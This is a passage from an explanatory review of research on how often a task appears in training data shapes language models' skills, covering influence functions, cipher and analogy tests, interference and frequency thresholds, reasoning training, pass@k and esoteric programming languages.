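The exact way to measure a document's effect would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model instead. If θ stands for the model's parameters and *f*(θ) for the log probability of the answer, the influence of document *x* is

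−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ).

L(*x*, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient, ∇L, shows how training on it would change the parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average error over all the training data around the current parameters, so H⁻¹ adjusts the change to account for the other documents. Multiplying the result by ∇*f* gives the effect on the answer. H is too large to calculate for models of this size, so the researchers approximated it.

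"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranks 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each tested model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked the model to calculate a two-step expression such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line, or solve a linear equation. If a model retrieved its answers, documents that contain them should rank near the top.

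The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared only twice in the smaller model and never in the larger one. The sample did include documents with answers to some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents ranked lower.

The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that explained the slope of a line in code or formulas. Documents also tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same type, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure from them. This was mostly not true of control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

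These findings are evidence against recall of individual answers, but not against the kind of recall that matters for ciphers, which is knowing one familiar variant and not its neighbours. A model that had learned only the 13 letter pairs of rot-13 would also draw on many documents that decode different messages, and no single document would contain its answer. Documents that influenced answers to one type of mathematical question mostly did not have a similar influence on other types, which suggests that the models learned something fairly specific to each task. Ruis and colleagues chose calculations that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the study does not show what happens on rare variants.

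Another limitation is that the sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text, so mathematical answers might depend on rare documents that it didn't include. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple sums, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view.

Later work has examined the method itself. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) retrained small models on controlled selections of text and found that influential documents are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, adds that the scores estimate how a trained model would respond if a document were given more weight, and do not directly predict what would happen without that document. Rankings of thousands of documents are therefore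 more trustworthy than claims about any one of them.

### Looking for the procedure inside the model

If a model adds by the school method, it should represent each carry internally, and changing that representation should change the answer accordingly. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Probes could read the carries from the model's internal state. But when Dalton replaced part of that state with the state from a sum with the opposite carry, the model rarely gave the answer that the school method predicts. One technique succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases and another in none of 64. The model may not use the carry information as the school method would. Alternatively, Dalton points out, the techniques may have changed the wrong part of the model.

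Some directions of change in a model's parameters barely affect its average error over the training text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that removing what the model stores in these directions harms its recitation of memorised passages, its factual recall and its arithmetic. So arithmetic seems to lie somewhere between memorisation and general reasoning.

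There is also evidence of more abstract processing. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes components that turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens are related, continue the pattern in these variables, and look up the token that belongs in the answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in puzzles with short strings of letters. Given two solved examples, two small models could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, as in *a b c* → *a b d*. They did worse at replacing the first letter with the one before it, as in *b c d* → *a c d*. On this second kind of puzzle, Gemma gave the right first letter only 24% of the time but always copied the last letter correctly. Apparently it could identify which letter had to stay the same but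 often failed to go backwards through the alphabet. A model can therefore have an abstract rule and still fail because it lacks a more specific skill.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Psychologists and computer scientists have argued about a similar distinction since 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on many analogy problems. A typical problem says that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* and asks what *i j k l* becomes. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was repeating familiar material, so they gave it similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. In an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n*, *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*. GPT-3 did much worse than people on these problems.

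Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these problems also require counting, because a model has to work out where each letter stands in the new alphabet. On their own version of the test, GPT-4 scored 22%. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people, using the code only to find the positions of letters. Itscored 22% again when told not to run code. A chain of thought helped, but less than code did.

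A detail in the preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) supports their explanation. They gave the version with code ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine wrong, each time assuming that the next letter was the right one instead of using code to measure the gap. It used code on the one problem it got right.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, disagree that the problems require counting. They argue that solving them only requires knowing which letter comes next. When they asked GPT-4 directly, it named the next letter in an altered alphabet every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Yet on the simplest analogies, GPT models did much worse with altered alphabets than with the ordinary one, while people did about equally well with both. Lewis and Mitchell add that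 code helps by turning the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this description but reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms.

Both sets of results can be right, because they test different skills. Lewis and Mitchell told GPT-4 the relation and asked for the letter. In an analogy, the model sees two letters and has to find the relation. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the distance between two letters only 11% of the time. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1's accuracy falls further the more an alphabet departs from the usual order. Heavier shuffling makes the alphabet less familiar but also gives the model more letters to look up, so this result doesn't show which of the two lowers accuracy.

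Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on grids of digits, where the task is to find the pattern and fill in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy, so not every unfamiliar change causes trouble. Trouble with counting does not explain the drop when the blank moved, so Webb and colleagues' explanation, though good for some failures with shuffled alphabets, does not extend to all rare variants.

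Part of GPT-4's difficulty with shift ciphers comes from handling letters, since it shifted numbers almost perfectly and letters badly. But this difficulty would affect rot-12 and rot-13 alike, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4 was much better at rot-13.

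## Whether frequency causes the skill, and how model size matters

GPT-4 decoded common shifts better than rare ones, but this alone doesn't prove that frequency caused the difference, because nobody assigned frequencies to the shifts at random. Some shifts, such as rot-1, are common because they are simple. Others, such as rot-3, come with better explanations, so a page about rot-3 may help a model more than a forum post in rot-13. Common text is also tokenized better. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging the most frequent strings of characters first, so a common word is often a single token, while a rare one takes several.

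Any of these could make a model better at common variants even if the number of examples made no difference. Comparing close neighbours such as rot-12 and rot-13 removes only some of these differences. A stronger test is to train new models and control how often the task appears. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a well-controlled version, in which four small models start from the same parameters and train on the same stream of ordinary text, except that examples of a task replace 0, 5, 15 or 30% of the sequences. Because training models from scratch is expensive, experiments of this kind use models much smaller than the leading ones.

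### The utility rule

Before these experiments, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn skills as separate units, starting with the ones the training data require most often. If skill frequencies follow a power law, this order would explain why models' average error falls so regularly as they grow. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a rival "domino" account, in which a network learns one skill after another. In one version, the tenth skill takes ten times as long as the first, however rare it is.

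Huang and colleagues add a second quantity to frequency. They analyse a simple network that has to learn several tasks at once. Each task has a number of features, and the strength of a feature is how much the error on that task falls when the network represents it. A network of width *N* has room for *N* features, which all the tasks must share. If task *k* has frequency π and its feature *j* has strength λ, the utility of that feature is

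*u*ₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. Its remaining error is the sum of the utilities of the other features.

Suppose that there are two tasks with frequencies 0.95 and 0.05, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The ranking then begins like this:

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
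|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. More training would not help, because replacing the common task's fourth feature with the rare task's first would raise the total error by about 0.009. A network with room for five features learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 61% of the error on that task. The rare task's second feature has a utility of 0.0125 and ranks only tenth.

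Near the boundary, a small change in frequency has a large effect. If the rare task made up 6% of the data instead of 5%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.06. That is just above the utility of the common task's fourth feature (0.94/16 ≈ 0.059), so even the four-feature network would learn the rare task's first feature.

Under this rule, a network can also learn a rare task before a more common one. A task with a frequency of 0.3 whose strength is spread evenly over ten features of 0.1 has a utility of only 0.03 per feature. A task with a frequency of 0.05 and a single feature of strength 1 has a utility of 0.05, so the network learns it first. Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks and found that frequency predicted which ones a network learned when all the tasks were equally complex. Utility still predicted the order when complexity varied, but frequency alone did not.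 Differences in complexity could distort comparisons between natural tasks in the same way, and nobody knows how to measure the feature strengths of a natural task.

### Interference from common tasks

Each network in these experiments could have learned any one of the tasks if trained on it alone. The narrow networks failed on rare tasks because of the training on other tasks that came between one rare example and the next.

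An example of the rare task moves the network's parameters a little towards solving it. The common examples that follow move them back, since a narrow network can still reduce its error on the common task by using the same parameters for that. In the smallest possible case, two tasks compete for a single feature. Huang and colleagues show that if the network starts close to the common solution, the share of a rare-task update that survives *G* common updates is about

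(1 − 2η)ᴳ,

where η is the size of each training step. With η = 0.001, about 14% is left after 1,000 common updates. The network learns a little and forgets it again, over and over.

A wider network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely. It then makes few errors on them, and because errors drive the updates, common examples barely change its parameters. If δ is the part of the common tasks that the network has not yet learned, the size of their combined update is at most proportional to √δ, so reducing δ by a factor of 100 reduces this limit by a factor of 10. The network therefore keeps what it learned from one rare example until it sees the next, and the gains add up.

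To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly after each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they gained. In a separate test, ten times as much training did not help networks that were too narrow for the rare tasks.

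There is also a more general reason to expect that small models can't always catch up. For a language model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, the average error is roughly

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Unlimited text removes the last term but leaves the middle one, *A*/*N*^α. With α ≈ 0.46, a model ten times as large has a middle term only 35% as big. Once the larger model has trained on enough text that its last term is smaller than the difference between the two middle terms, its error is lower than the small model could reach with any amount of text. Huang and colleagues present this argument only as motivation, because the formula may not hold for unlimited text.

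### Invented tasks in ordinary text

The simple network is very different from a language model, so the researchers repeated the test with real text. They trained models with the OLMo architecture and 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of the public corpus Dolma. They added examples of two tasks they had invented to this text.

Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two other words, depending on whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the example *address analyze pony*, *pony* means that *address has* the lower value. In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose value equals the sum of the two values mod 100. Half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs went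 into the training text and half into the test. A model that only memorised examples would fail on the unseen pairs, so a model has to work out something about the hidden values to succeed.

This design removes the confounders that affect ciphers. No web page explains the tasks, their difficulty is the same at every frequency, and every item is a single token. The frequencies ranged from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a full run of 50,000 batches.

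Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and also answered unseen pairs correctly. In the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went from memorising pairs to solving new ones. The researchers also followed two natural tasks in Dolma, including ordinary addition, and found that each model learned the natural and invented tasks in order of frequency. Because the training runs for models of one size differed only in how often the invented task appeared, they are much better evidence that frequency causes skill than any comparison between existing ciphers.

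The effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same error on the task once they reached the same error on general text, and larger models only got there sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while their error on general text continued to fall. Larger models also did better at this frequency for the same amount of computation. Below some frequency, a small model seems to stop learning the task altogether, rather than just learning it more slowly.

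Spacing affected performance as the interference account predicts. Huang and colleagues inserted 1 example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. The total was always the same, but the models did worse on the task when the gaps were long. Short gaps made almost no difference. A count of how often a task occurs in a corpus does not capture spacing, so a thousand examples in one archive of forum posts could have a different effect from a thousand scattered over the whole corpus.

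The researchers also looked inside a model that had learned the comparison task and found that a single direction in its internal state encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they changed a token's position along this direction, the model's answer changed as predicted 96% of the time, so the model had learned an ordering and was using it. They then compared the direction of training updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Training on ordinary text thus disturbed the relevant part of the small model at random but left that part of the larger model alone.

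Huang and colleagues list several limits. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns anyway, so tasks that are much rarer may behave differently. In the language models, they varied only the frequency of tasks, not their complexity. They also don't claim that interference fully explains why larger models learn more, since larger models can represent more and need fewer examples. Finally, later training can still teach a small model a task that it missed in pretraining.

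### Frequency thresholds

If models have limited capacity and use it for the most useful things first, skill should appear rather suddenly as frequency rises. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* when they mixed invented biographies into educational web text. The table shows how many of the biographical facts a 70-million-parameter model could recall at each share of biographies in its training text.

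| Share of biographies | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7% | 28% | 40% | 58% |

When biographies made up 20% of the training text, the model recalled almost nothing, even after much longer training that repeated each biography about 3,000 times. The examples' share of the text therefore matters as well as their number, possibly because other text keeps overwriting what the model has learned.

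Gu and colleagues even improved recall by removing training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 56% of the biographies and repeated those more often, the model recalled 40% of the facts. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and the model recalled almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern for a procedure, calculating the slope between two points. They replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematical corpus with their own examples of the calculation. Accuracy on new questions rose sharply once this corpus's share of the training data or the size of the model passed a threshold. Coordinates from 0 to 99 allow 99 million possible questions, so recall of individual answers is unlikely to explain much of this rise.

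The frequency threshold for learning a fact falls as models grow. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly proportional to 1/*M*^1.15, where *M* is the model's size. A model ten times as large could thus learn facts about 14 times as rare. This fits the results for shift ciphers, where the largest version of Llama 3.1 did far better than the smallest. But larger models also make fewer mistakes in long chains of thought, so frequency thresholds may not be the main reason for that gap.

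Gu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once because of the cost, and the biographies they used are much more uniform than real text. They expect less abrupt changes when a dataset mixes easy and hard material, although each fact or procedure may still have its own threshold.

Merullo and colleagues found thresholds in ordinary pretraining text, for facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They used their linear formulas to edit the model's internal state, for example to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. If such edits nearly always work, the model represents the relation in a simple, linear way. They worked more than 90% of the time on average once the subjects and answers of a relation had occurred together often enough:

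| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The stage of training made little difference. After only 41 billion tokens, the OLMo models had good linear representations of relations that had passed the threshold. The smallest model needed the most examples, which agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

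These thresholds are total counts, but 3,000 examples did not help the small model of Gu and colleagues. The two results are probably compatible, because a model with 70 million parameters can forget each example before the next one arrives. A model with billions of parameters forgets less between examples, so the total count may be a fair guide to what it has learned.

The evidence from Merullo and colleagues is correlational, because they did not change the training text, and it concerns names, not procedures. A model can also answer correctly without a linear representation. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the edits worked 44% of the time.

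### Rare words in a familiar procedure

A model that has learned a procedure well may still apply it badly to rare items. Copying is a good test of this because it doesn't require knowing what the items mean. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed models a random series of words, repeated its beginning, and checked whether the model continued with the word that had come next the first time. Rare words tend to be longer than common ones and are more often capitalized, so they used only lower-case, single-token words and matched the rare and common words for length.

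The smallest of the five models tested from Pythia, an open family from EleutherAI, has 70 million parameters. It was right 30% of the time with the rarest of four groups of words and 67% with the most common. The other four models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, scored at least 93% with every group. For this task, a modest increase in size removed almost all of the effect of frequency.

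Bayat Makou and colleagues also searched for the internal connections that do the copying. The models appear to use one method for all the words. The search found partly different connections for rare and common words, but connections found for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97% as much as on the group they were found for.

An earlier study, *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), reports that copying got worse with rarer tokens even in Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more. It ranked tokens by their position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which roughly follows frequency. Tokens late in that list probably differ from early ones in other ways, and the later study removed those differences. But the later study left its rarest words out of the main comparison because too few met its conditions. It therefore shows that larger models have little trouble with moderately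 rare words, but it doesn't settle what happens with extremely rare ones.

### Whether one procedure can build skill in another

Huang and colleagues used tasks that have nothing in common with the rest of the training data. In their simple network, no two tasks share a feature, so learning one cannot help with another. Their language models had to learn relations between random words. Rot-12, by contrast, shares almost everything with rot-13, so a model that knows rot-13 could in principle learn rot-12 from few examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions an account of learning in which broad training first supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If so, common tasks would help rare ones as well as compete with them.

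In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of such sharing in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way, gets 14 and converts this to February. When the researchers copied part of its internal state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, it usually answered February. The same 28 units in one layer do the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Llama therefore needs only enough text about months to learn how months and numbers correspond, not enough to learn addition from it.

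Sharing has limits, however. For intervals of up to one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions, but it failed when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. Most of its errors on the calendar and clock questions came when the answer passed the end of a cycle. When it answered a month question wrongly, the correct sum could still be recovered in 63% of tests. For "twenty months after October", the model could perform the common step of adding 10 and 20 to get 30, but fail at the rarer last step of converting 30 to June.

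In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested transfer by training small networks first on sequences generated by a simple program, such as correctly nested brackets, and then on a different task. One such task was to find the value paired with a given key in a list of 30 pairs. Networks trained only on this task gave the right value about 10% of the time, compared with 98% for networks trained on brackets first, presumably because matching a closing bracket to its partner also requires looking back to the right place. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the first-stage sequences, which keeps the symbols' frequencies but destroys the pattern.

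The effect of the first stage depended heavily on the pair of tasks. The table gives accuracy after training on two other kinds of sequence. The network had to remove repeated items from a list in one, and predict the next state of a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule called Rule 110 in the other. In reversed addition, the digits run from right to left.

| First stage | Finding a value | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
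|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Removing repeats | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Rule 110 | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Parts of both networks | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% |

Training first on removing repeats helped with sorting but seriously hurt reversed addition, and training first on Rule 110 did the opposite. The last row shows a network that took its attention layers, which move information between positions, from the first network and its remaining layers from the second. It did better than an untrained start on all four tasks. The harm was therefore avoidable, because some parts of a trained network carried over well while others interfered.

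The benefits also extended to ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues found that a first stage of about 2 million tokens, equal to 0.3% of the web text that followed, let a model reach the same error with 55% of that text. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics, which used a somewhat longer first stage. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also benefited. The researchers point out that these models are still small and were trained on less text for their size than leading models are.

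Learning rot-13 evidently didn't teach GPT-4 most of rot-12, even if training on brackets can teach a network to look things up. This is perhaps because GPT-4 relied partly on remembered letter pairs, which don't carry over to other shifts as a general method would. More rot-13 text could strengthen either the remembered pairs or the general method, so how far a skill spreads to rare variants depends on which of the two the model learned in pretraining, as well as on how often the common variant occurs.

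## What reasoning training changes

Larger models can learn rarer tasks in pretraining, but developers now also train some language models further to make them reasoning models. They have the model attempt problems with checkable answers, then adjust it to make chains of thought like the successful ones more probable. Unlike pretraining, this reinforcement learning favours correct answers even when they are improbable as text, so it could weaken the effects of frequency.

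### o1 on common and rare variants

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, published a month later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on five of their pairs of common and rare variants: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, arithmetic formulas and sorting. Each earlier model had a large gap on at least some of these pairs, but o1-preview scored about the same on both variants in all five. It spelled acronyms correctly from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4 had nearly always failed with second letters.

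Output probability still had a large effect on accuracy. When decoding shift ciphers, o1-preview was right 92% of the time for the most probable answers but only 47% for the least probable. It also did worse on improbable answers when it translated Pig Latin, swapped articles or reversed lists of words.

Reasoning training thus seemed to have removed the effect of task frequency but not that of output probability. However, near-perfect scores can make an effect hard to detect, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose that a rare variant always makes the odds of an error four times as high. A model that gets 80% of the common variant right will then get 50% of the rare one right, but a model that gets 99.9% of the common variant right will get 99.6% of the rare one right. On 100 questions of each variant, the second model would make an average of 0.1 errors against 0.4, and most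 tests of that size would show no difference.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with *i*, so the model had to compare at least the second letters. o1-preview now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they compared rot-13 with rot-12 on sentences of varying probability. Accuracy was about equal on probable sentences but higher for rot-13 on less probable ones. Task frequency still affected performance on both tasks, but the original tests had been too easy to show it.

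### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but disclosed how many tokens they contained, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. On ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare variant than for the common one, although its accuracy was nearly identical. Frequency can therefore affect how many tokens a model uses without affecting its accuracy. A model that answers directly can't work longer on a rare variant, so any extra difficulty leads to errors. A reasoning model can respond to the difficulty by checking its work and starting again, which makes its chain of thought longer.

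However, the token counts are weaker evidence than the harder tests. In three of the five pairs, including sorting, the best-controlled one, o1-preview used almost the same number of tokens for both variants. The differences in the other two pairs could also be explained by the symmetry of rot-13 and the extra step that finding a word's second letter may take.

Chain length is also hard to interpret in general, because it can reflect either how unfamiliar a task is or how hard it is. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that when models solve mazes, chain length depends on how much a maze differs from those in training, not on how much computation it requires. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) notes that reasoning models often write more on harder problems, and that length alone doesn't show whether a model is doing more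 of the same work or working differently. A longer chain on one variant of a task therefore suggests that the variant is rarer in training only when both variants are equally hard.

A difference in token use becomes a difference in accuracy when the model reaches its token limit. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B had to decode random words encrypted with a shift cipher. It kept treating its results as possible mistakes because they were not English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 did the same and wrote a very long chain of thought, but it decoded the message.

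McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect of output probability. The first, which these doubts fit, is that a reasoning model may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. The second is that the model still writes each step by predicting text, so likely text has an advantage throughout the chain.

Within limits, more reasoning effort reduces errors. In the shift-cipher tests by Chen and colleagues, o3-mini's error rate fell from 6.4% at low effort to 2.6% at medium and 1.6% at high. But some tasks don't benefit, and on counting tasks the median gain from a chain of thought was zero.

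### New procedures or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model procedures that it never learned in pretraining, or it might only make the model use what it already knows more reliably. The usual test gives the model several attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

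1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Researchers call the average of this over a set of problems pass@*k*. With many attempts, even a rare success counts, so pass@*k* for large *k* indicates which problems are within the model's reach. Training can raise accuracy on the first attempt and still reduce the number of problems within reach, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
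|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found a mild version of this in Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that this training finds essentially no new solutions, but a small drop in one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern on factual questions. The trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made it easier for the models to recall facts they already stored.

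Other experiments found real gains. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search for information scored higher with two attempts than the original model with sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics problems. The choice of training problems also matters. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a curriculum adapted to the limits of a model's ability often raised results at both small and large *k*, while ordinary reinforcement learning was less dependable at 256 attempts.

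Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain much of this disagreement. They trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on invented arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 on such problems but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose too, provided that the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

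A second experiment by the same researchers bears directly on task frequency. They wrote the same kinds of problems in two settings, contexts A and B. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in context A, but only the simplest, with two operations, in context B. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, at all lengths. The model failed to carry its skill over to context B when that context had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations there.

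A threshold makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur. Zhang and colleagues drew six attempts per problem. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one of six right in 47% of cases, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so in only 0.6%, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only in models that already had the component skills.

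Rare shifts and number bases often meet this condition. In base 7, for example, the smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested rarely solved a three-digit addition on its first attempt but nearly always solved it within 32 attempts, so training would only need to make it more reliable. Rot-12 makes up far less than 1% of web text, but the 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to large models, because frequency thresholds fall as models grow. Developers can also add missing examples late in training. Zhang and colleagues got better results on the hardest problems, using the same amount of computation, when they trained on moderately hard problems with ordinary next-token prediction before reinforcement learning.

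### Obscure programming languages

Programming offers a harder test of rarity, because the same problem can be solved in a common language and in one that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems in five languages invented mainly as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid, and Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like play scripts.

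An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* estimated that these languages had 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. It compared scores of 0–11% with the 85–95% that the same models reached on standard programming tests, but the comparison was loose because those tests use different problems. The revised paper fixes this by also setting the 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, where the best models solved all of them. It also replaces the estimate of training data with a count of public GitHub repositories. Python has 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

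The prompts included documentation for the language. Three solved examples raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point. It helped more to run the program and show the model the errors: with up to five rounds of this, GPT-5.4 went from 2.5% to 11.2% in Befunge-98, the best score in the study. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four levels. GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model and ran at a very high effort setting, so reasoning training alone did not make up for the unfamiliar languages. (A limit of 32,000 tokens per response may have cut some of its reasoning short.)

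Examples can help more when a rare language resembles a common one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from rarity, because the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. This argument is weak because skill at mathematics doesn't make it easy to keep track of hundreds of memory cells, and good human programmers find Brainfuck laborious too. Their evidence from errors is also mixed. They link invalid programs to the rarest languages, but GPT-5.4 wrote mostly valid programs in Befunge-98 and no valid ones in Whitespace, even though Befunge-98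 has fewer repositories (86 against 125). They acknowledge that a causal test would need an invented language of matched complexity, with researchers controlling the amount of training text.

### Tools as a way round rarity

These scores went out of date within months. In March 2026, the best result for any single language on the *EsoLang-Bench* website was 13.8%, by OpenAI's coding agent Codex in Brainfuck. By June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) had tested six agents that could edit files and run programs any number of times. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, with up to three submissions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

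This table follows GPT-5.4 through the three set-ups:

| | Documentation only | Up to five rounds of error messages | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

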